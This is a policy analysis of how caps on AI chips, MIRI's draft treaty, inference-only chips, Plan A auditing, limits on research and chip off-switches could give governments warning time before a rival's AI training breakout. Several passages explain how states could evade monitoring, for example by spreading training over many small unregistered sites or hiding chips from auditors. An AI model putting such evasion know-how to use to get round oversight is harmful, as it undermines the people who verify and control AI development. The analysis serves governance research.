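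The limit also depends on how quickly the rival detects and responds. If detection and response took 30 days each, the limits would triple, to 240,000 chips for the smaller run and 2.4 million for the larger one. The larger run, at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, can't efficiently use many more than 2.4 million chips, so a rival that fast would hardly need a cap if it were worried only about this run being started from scratch.

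The largest omission is automated research. In the middle case used earlier, 80,000 chips could run about 40,000 agents, more than Anthropic had at work on its main internal platform in August 2026. If the agents made training four times as efficient, the 180-day run would take 45 days on the same chips, and a rival that only counted chips would not detect the change. But running the agents would leave few chips for experiments, so finding that improvement could take much longer than the four months assumed earlier.

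### Four kinds of cap

A cap on the total stock of chips slows every route that needs them, but only if it is tight enough. Cutting the American stock from 23 million chips to 3 million, China's level, would barely slow a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because the United States would still have all the chips the run could use. A national cap would also have to cover chips rented abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. US export law covers the sale of those chips but not remote access to them.

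A cap on growth doesn't change today's breakout time, but it stops new chips from shortening it. Better methods would still shorten it. A country held at a million chips now needs 145 days for the larger run, but a year later it would need only about 48 days to get the same result.

A cap on the size of any one site mainly affects ordinary training, which needs fast links. If no site could hold more than 80,000 chips, a state could still join eight of them with distributed training. Even if that wasted a third of the computing, the smaller run would take 34 days, compared with 180 at a single site. Setting up the links and software might take longer than the run. Reinforcement learning and automated research would hardly slow down, since both spread easily across sites.

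Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and also limit computing speed. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets the speed limit at 10²⁰ FLOP a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a system at that limit would need 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, allows a tenth of that speed, so the same run would take about eight years. In effect, each pair of limits sets a minimum breakout time, provided the state can't combine several systems.

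A cap on chip production works slowly. If factories stopped making AI chips and an assumed fifth of the American stock wore out each year, the stock would take ten years to fall to 2.5 million and fifteen to fall to 800,000. Efficiency gains at the past rate would far outpace that decline. But a production cap is easier to enforce than the other caps because few companies make the essential equipment and parts. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

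| Cap | Runs in declared data centers | Automated research | Secret projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock | Slower if the cap is tight enough | Fewer agents and experiments | No direct effect |
| Growth rate | Stops new chips from making them faster | Stops the number of agents growing with the stock | Fewer new chips to divert |
| Size of one site | Slower until the state can link its sites | Almost no effect | Little effect, since hidden sites are likely to be small |
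| Chip production | Slower after many years | Fewer agents after many years | Cuts off new supply |

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is a draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It is meant to prevent superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades. Most chips would keep running existing models while inspectors checked how they were used, and there would be no cap on the total stock of chips.

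The draft has three thresholds for training:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run, submit code and data, use only approved methods and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorized exceptions such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology |
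| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban on new models starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model, and because better methods would make each FLOP count for more. If methods became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁴ FLOP a year after the draft appeared would achieve as much as V3's full training computation would have when it appeared. The limit on further training is close to what DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1, which was 5% of V3's computation, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

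Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary, and file a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connections. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so small unregistered clusters would be too slow to break the main rule by themselves.

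Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated because a few large sites are easier to watch, and to disable if a government breaks the agreement. A cap on site size would spread the same chips over more places, giving inspectors more sites to visit and a rival more sites to strike.

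New chips would be monitored from the time they left the factory, and production would stop wherever inspectors couldn't track it. The United States and China, as the first members of the agreement's executive council, could also limit how many AI chips are made each year. The draft describes this limit as a protection against rapid breakout. It would allow replacements and modest growth but no stockpiling.

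The draft also restricts research, because a limit on training computation alone would become less effective over time. The ban would cover better general training methods, distributed training that escapes monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that tracking them is conceivable. The ban would still severely restrict science, and they acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea. They propose it because a single invention can undo years of limits. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of progress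 at the usual rate.

In April 2026 the team amended the definition of a cluster. Under the amendment, described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the old definition, an evader could have spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and linked them over the internet. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The memory limit matters most for older chips, which have more memory relative to their speed. It reduces the number of 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100s allowed in an unregistered cluster from about 50 to 16.

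MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. An evader would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might reveal the project. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact figures.

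The draft is much stronger on detection than on response. If a state expelled the inspectors, other countries would know at once, but the state would still have its chips. With a million of them, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes and finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in two weeks. Scher and colleagues discuss this objection and say that if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided the extra time wasn't clearly worth losing the services those chips provide, and they are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. The research ban might help by leaving the state with old methods, but nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take with those methods.

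### Restricting chips while algorithms advance

In the debate over Plan A, one participant proposed that governments control AI mainly through heavy restrictions on the supply of chips. They would let research on algorithms continue, but expect it to slow because scientists would have fewer chips for experiments. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but gave no calculation.

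How well a cap would work depends on how much computing researchers need to invent better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and counted how many of them could have been developed under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Doubling a cap would also make little difference, because the innovations needed such different amounts of computing. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that more chips allow more experiments and so produce more improvements.

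Both could be partly right. Researchers may be able to invent a method on a few chips even if it is only useful in very large runs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress came from such methods. A tight supply cap would then limit the use of these methods more than their invention. This would help while the cap lasted, but methods invented in the meantime could make a breakout much faster if the cap later failed.

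Scarce computing could give governments much more warning by slowing gains in AI efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a safe limit on chips halves every 7.6 months. If scarcity slowed the gains to an assumed 1.5-fold a year, the limit would halve every 20 months. Governments would have more time to adjust it but would still have to keep lowering it.

Another participant wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research as well, to keep efficient algorithms from spreading. A defender of Plan A replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems are. With secrecy, a rival would also know less about how much computing a breakout now takes.

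### What a cap would cost

By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 80,000 H100s draw about 80 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a slightly larger, 100-megawatt American data center and valued it at roughly $10 billion over its life, with revenue of nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. The tightest caps would therefore leave the United States with less than one such site, in a year when its largest technology companies plan to spend about $670 billion on computing. People who use AI for medicine, research or ordinary work would also lose services, and the model doesn't include those losses.

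MIRI's draft avoids much of this loss by keeping existing models in service. The world would still lose whatever benefits better models might have brought, which Scher and colleagues accept because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that better AI would reduce it, could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

A growth cap would be far cheaper for companies than scrapping chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a data center a year late costs about 5.5% of its lifetime value, or $550 million for the site they model, but the owner still has a valuable data center. Slowing construction is therefore more politically plausible than a cut of 97% or more, though it does much less to preserve warning time.

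### Unequal starting positions

The United States has more than seven times as many AI chips as China, so every simple rule favors one side. Limiting each country to 800,000 chips would require the United States to give up 97% of its stock and China 73%. An equal percentage cut, or a freeze on growth, would preserve the American lead.

Production quotas have the same problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the AI chips China makes in 2026 to have only 1 to 2% of the total computing power of those the United States makes. The same quota for both countries would restrain American companies long before Chinese ones, and quotas based on current output would keep China far behind.

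Naval limits between the world wars are a discouraging precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships and allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could keep. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

Limits on training are easier to make equal, because 10²⁴ FLOP is the same for everyone. The United States would give up its lead in new models, a loss that Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their draft, but it could keep its larger fleet of chips for serving customers. China might still object that the fleet would give America an advantage if the agreement collapsed. For a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, that advantage is smaller than it appears from total chip counts, since both countries have enough chips to finish in about two months, though China would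 have to commit most of its stock.

### Would a larger lead be safer?

Anthropic would rather widen the American lead than cap both sides, as would Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In May 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls and action against Chinese companies that distill American models. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that in a close race companies release models too quickly and governments hesitate to regulate them. It also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if America is well ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues made a similar argument in June, adding that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. They want democracies to gain ground on their rivals, but say AI construction as a whole doesn't need to speed up.

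Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, since it sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. But its argument has some support from Gan's model, in which a leader with a large margin can pause at less risk.

The leader could use its lead to proceed cautiously, but nothing obliges it to. Scher and colleagues would also object that superintelligence nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Under MAIM, the rival's reaction matters too. A 12- to 24-month lead might reassure the United States but alarm China, giving China more reason to attack early and less reason to sign an agreement that froze the gap.

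Export controls cap one country's supply of computing, but they wouldn't guarantee 180 days of warning even in that country. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing as China's AI sector. If America's stock stayed at its current size, China would have about 2.1 million H100 equivalents, enough to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 69 days if it used all of them. To stretch that run to 180 days, the controls would have to shrink China's stock to 800,000. They would not lengthen an American breakout.

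## Could other limits preserve the warning without a cap?

A cap preserves warning by making the training run longer. Governments might get the same warning from chips that can't train, earlier detection, limits on what companies do before a breakout, or a faster response. One of the earlier cases in which the rival was too late can serve as a test. A state with a million H100 equivalents aims for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and has already done three-quarters of the computation. The last quarter is reinforcement learning, which is assumed to use the chips half as efficiently as pretraining, so it takes 72 days instead of 36. The state starts this stage on day 28, finishes it on day 100 and completes testing on day 114. The rival reaches a finding on day 75 and strikes on day 145, so it has to gain more than 45 days to interrupt the training.

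### Chips that can only run approved models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train models and make inference-only chips instead. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that the new chips would only run approved models, so they couldn't advance the frontier even if someone stole or smuggled them. Krueger helped write the proposal and wants an indefinite international moratorium on AI development.

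Three of the other authors write in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. One option is to build the design and weights of an approved model into the chip. Chips like this exist, but they aren't very attractive while developers replace their best models so often. A pause would remove that drawback. Scientists could still train models for declared research at internationally governed sites.

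The proposal would lengthen conversion time. A campus with fast links might switch from inference to training in one to three weeks, but a campus full of inference-only chips would need new chips that can train models. Nobody would be making those by then, so the state would first have to build its own chip factory.

How much else the chips prevent depends on their design. If they can run any model, a state could use them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, a step that took four-fifths of the computing for INTELLECT-2. Chips that accept only approved weights would be much less useful for this, because each training update produces new, unapproved weights. Neither design would stop a state from using agents built on approved models to look for better training methods, although it would need other chips to test and use what they found.

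These chips aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated they would take one to four years, because designers would have to make them deliberately bad at training.

### How long the old chips would remain a danger

Until governments retire the training-capable chips that companies already own, a state can use them to break out. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician and co-author of the proposal, argues that cheating on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. He says OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. But a state trying to finish before anyone noticed could use four times as many chips and do the same work in four to six weeks. Assuming each chip is as fast as 2.5 H100s, that would take less than a twentieth of the American stock. Fithian adds that China has less hardware than OpenAI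 alone, but Epoch AI's estimates put the two roughly level at the end of 2025. In any case, China would also want protection against an American breakout.

The proposal would phase out the old chips as inference-only chips became available. The table shows how long the United States would take to reduce its stock of training-capable chips from 23 million H100 equivalents to the level at which a from-scratch training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take 180 days. That level is 800,000 today and falls as training becomes more efficient.

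| Old chips retired each year | No efficiency gains | 1.5-fold gain a year | Threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 years | Never | Never |
| 50% | 4.9 years | 11.7 years | Never |
| 80% | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 6.6 years |

"Never" means that the compute needed for training falls faster than the number of chips. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, as it has in the past, the United States would have to retire more than two-thirds of its remaining chips each year to make any progress. A pause might slow those efficiency gains. China has only 3 million chips to retire, so it would reach the same level in about two years if it retired 50% a year and efficiency did not improve.

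Waiting for suitable inference-only chips would add to the delay, unless governments are willing to retire chips before they have replacements. In the test case, the rival gains nothing while the state still has a million old chips. Replacing the American stock would also have cost about $700 billion at the H100's 2025 price, although newer chips cost less for the same speed and companies would replace many of their existing chips within a few years anyway.

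An article in Mint acknowledges that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of existing chips. It also warns that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists, because nobody could train a competing model.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would let computing keep growing, but only where both the United States and China can watch it. "We’re not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

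Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed to Plan A, describes how the plan would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips by telling designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors would check that the monitoring equipment was working. Existing companies would still train models there and sell access to them. A ceiling would limit how capable the models could be, and both countries would raise it at the same rate.

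Plan A mainly shortens the detection delay. Suppose auditors report a breakout on day 14, when the state starts converting its data centers, instead of day 75. With the same 70-day response, the rival strikes on day 84, which is 61 days earlier and, in the test case, 16 days before training ends.

The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Astral Codex Ten expects it to take only one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme that would need purpose-built verification hardware and a separate data center that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes software that locates chips by measuring signal delays as a near-term option, but says tamper-resistant hardware needs more research. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, but only two cap chip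 production.

If either country stopped trusting the monitors, the remaining options would be costly. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests giving inspectors full visibility into every job or, as a last resort, disconnecting the chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Disconnecting the chips would be as effective as a very tight cap and would cost about as much, because the chips could no longer serve customers.

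### The chips that auditors never see

Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, while Krueger's figure for the hardwired pause is more than 99.9%. These percentages imply very different numbers of hidden chips. Of the roughly 32 million H100 equivalents that existed in mid-2026, missing 1.5% would leave 480,000 hidden and missing 0.1% would leave 32,000. By the run-time formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about ten months on 480,000 chips and about 12 years on 32,000.

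Growth in the legal stock of chips wouldn't lengthen those ten months, even if it made the hidden chips a smaller share of the total. Satariano and colleagues project 200 million chips worldwide at the end of 2028, and 500,000 hidden chips would be 0.25% of that.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This can be true even if a single large training run takes ten months, because the project would need many experiments and several generations of models, and legal developers would keep improving their own models in the meantime.

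### Objections to Plan A

Computing would keep growing during Plan A's five-year pause. In Gan's main example, such growth ends an agreement after 18.9 months. Auditors at every large site might make monitoring cheaper than Gan assumes, which would extend the agreement in the model. But Gan's follower starts six months behind, while in Plan A both countries are at the same ceiling, so a cheater would be ahead almost at once. The rival would have to respond before that lead became decisive.

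Auditors also do little to address Davidson's dry-tinder objection. If the agreement collapsed in 2033 and a year of progress took 32 days, as in the calculation that allows for unavoidable waits, a rival that needed 70 days to respond would be too late even if the auditors warned it on the first day. Plan A would therefore have to include a faster response.

A slower schedule also has dangers. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, citing the expiry of New START in 2026. It adds that better chips and algorithms may one day let someone train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. The plan is therefore designed to rely on the agreement for only a decade or two.

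Plan A may also be hard to adopt politically, since it deliberately assumes that the United States makes only good decisions. China at least has a selfish reason to agree, because an enforced tie would be better for it than losing the race. Semafor notes that supporters of faster AI development have criticized the plan because they don't accept that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

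### Limits on what companies do with AI

Governments could also restrict work that would speed up a later breakout, without restricting chips. Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but say the government would have to prepare now to have this option later.

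These limits can only affect what a state has on day 0, because a state that breaks out will ignore them from then on. If training becomes three times as efficient over the next year, the 72 days of training in the test case shrink to 24. Banning the research that produces those gains would preserve at most 48 days of warning in the first year.

Moving only some of the resources would do much less. Suppose a company has to take half of its research computing away from the risky work, and research speed rises with the square root of computing, as in Gan's model. The work then slows by 29%, but efficiency still improves about 2.2-fold in a year. Training takes 33 days instead of 24, which gives the rival nine extra days. Fist and colleagues are trying to make AI research safer and don't claim to give rivals more warning, so this result doesn't show that their proposal fails at its own aim.

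The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stricter version. The first of its four options for the United States is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing to run inference for outside users. This would also stop most of the companies' own experiments and research agents. But the government could still convert the chips in weeks, or pose as a customer and use rented agents for research. The AI Futures Project regards the rule as a stopgap.

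Checking compliance with limits on research is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having software scan users' requests and models' answers for forbidden research. The software would work only on monitored chips, and inference needs so few chips that inspectors would have to cover virtually every relevant cluster. In the middle case used earlier, one agent needs about two H100s. The 32,000 chips hidden under Krueger's estimate could therefore run 16,000 agents, about half as many as were working on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The 480,000 chips hidden under Plan A's estimate could run 240,000 agents.

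Human inspectors could do some of the checking sooner than software could. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with access to buildings, staff messages and work records, and argues that they could verify limits on AI development without new technology. If so, the rival would have a finding within perhaps two weeks (an assumption), about as quickly as under Plan A. However, the inspectors would learn many of the companies' secrets, and they could inspect only companies they knew about.

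### Limits on the models themselves

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass shared limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

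Developers could use better training methods to get around a FLOP threshold but not a perplexity limit, because a model trained with those methods would reach the perplexity limit sooner. A perplexity limit would cover reinforcement learning less well, because that training can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. That may be why Pachocki also wants to use other measurements.

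*AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, an essay on LessWrong, would set the limit according to how much warning governments need. It recommends permitting a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to fully automate AI research or build an AI that can help carry out biological attacks. The margin is wide so that governments would still have at least a year if an estimate of three years proved too high.

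The essay treats limits on models and limits on chips as substitutes. In its rough example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many. If someone published a powerful open-weight model or a better algorithm, governments would lower the chip limit or withdraw the strongest permitted models.

The essay proposes destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. By its figures, open-weight models are six to eight months behind, so deleting the closed ones can't set anyone back further than that. Its author also thinks fully automated research is only one to two years away at the current pace. The two add up to roughly 1.5 to 2.7 years, so deletion might just reach the two-year minimum, but only if the state breaking out worked no faster than companies do now. Customers would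 also lose the best models they have.

If the United States alone limited computing or automated research, it would also lose part of its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers. According to the article, the United States would probably keep some of its lead, because Chinese companies are short of chips and would have less new American work to learn from.

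### A faster response

In the test case, the rival spends 28 days on diplomacy, 28 on cyber sabotage and 14 on preparing a strike. An agreed procedure could shorten the diplomacy. For example, a treaty might require a government to explain any suspicious change within two days and admit inspectors within a week. If the explanation failed and the rival then skipped sabotage, it could strike on day 96 instead of day 145 and interrupt the training four days before it finished.

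Prepared countermeasures could be faster and less violent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that stop working unless they receive fresh licenses. The key for checking a license is part of the circuit, so the owner can't simply install a different one. In the paper's example, each part of the chip uses two licenses a day, so the chip might stop about half a day after licenses stop arriving. If every chip needed licenses from both countries, and the rival took a week after its finding on day 75 to decide to withhold its licenses, training would stop around day 83, a gain of about 62 days.

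Shutting the chips down completely would also cut off any customers they still served. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) explores a milder option, a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down only when necessary. The paper cites a review that found that most such enforcement mechanisms are policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build. Off-switches also have the same phase-out problem as inference-only chips, because they could not stop a breakout on existing chips that lack them.

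Governments could also keep large data centers easy to disable by building them above ground and far from cities, where a rival could attack them, or by placing them in a third country that could cut the power. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited American and Soviet missile defenses, which left both countries open to retaliation. Keeping data centers exposed would make a threat to disable them more believable but save little time, because most of the delay comes from deciding to act.

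### The danger of acting too soon

A fast response leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. With the invented inputs used earlier, a rival that acted on the first sign would act on a false alarm about twice a year. Waiting for a second sign would cut that to about once every ten years.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the response. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures for a smaller center, one with a million H100s might earn about $2 billion a month, so a mistaken ten-day shutdown would cost around $650 million. Two governments could agree in advance to compensate the owner. A mistaken missile strike would be irreversible and might start a war.

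Even a reversible switch could make a crisis worse. If each country can turn off the other's chips within a day, each has a reason to do it first. A state planning a breakout could also disable its rival's chips so that the rival couldn't match its effort, and hackers who stole the keys could disable both countries' chips. Requiring a joint panel to approve each shutdown would reduce these dangers, but a government breaking out would try to delay the panel's decision.

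### How the options compare with a cap

The time gained applies to the test case, in which the rival must gain more than 45 days. Most of these numbers depend on the assumptions already given.

| Limit | Routes covered | Time gained | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips | Converted data centers, further training and, less reliably, automated research | 72 days if it halves a million chips, little if the state keeps several million | Governments can count large declared sites now, hidden ones less reliably | Over 95% of American chips |
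| Hardwired pause | Training on new chips, but not research by approved models | None until the old chips are gone, then possibly years | 1–4 years for the chips, then the phase-out | Replacing old chips, no new frontier models |
| Plan A | All work at declared sites, but not at hidden ones | 61 days | 1–2 years for monitoring, by a contributor's estimate | Moving chips, exposing secrets |
| Limits on use | Research that would speed up a later breakout | Prevents a loss of up to 48 days in the first year | Human inspectors soon, software checks later | Slower progress, part of the American lead if it acts alone |
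| Faster response | Any route, once the rival has a finding | 49 days with agreed procedures, about 62 with off-switches | Procedures need only an agreement, off-switches need new chips | False alarms, pressure to act first |

Some of the options work much better together. In the shortest of the earlier cases, a state with a million chips has already done three-quarters of a Grok 4-sized run. The rest is again reinforcement learning at half the efficiency of pretraining, so it takes seven days and ends on day 35. Plan A's auditors would warn the rival on day 14, but a 70-day response would end on day 84. Off-switches alone wouldn't stop the run, because the rival wouldn't have a finding until day 75. With both the auditors and the off-switches, the rival could shut down the chips around day 22, six days before training was due to begin. That would require off-switches in nearly all the declared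 chips and a government willing to use them within a week.
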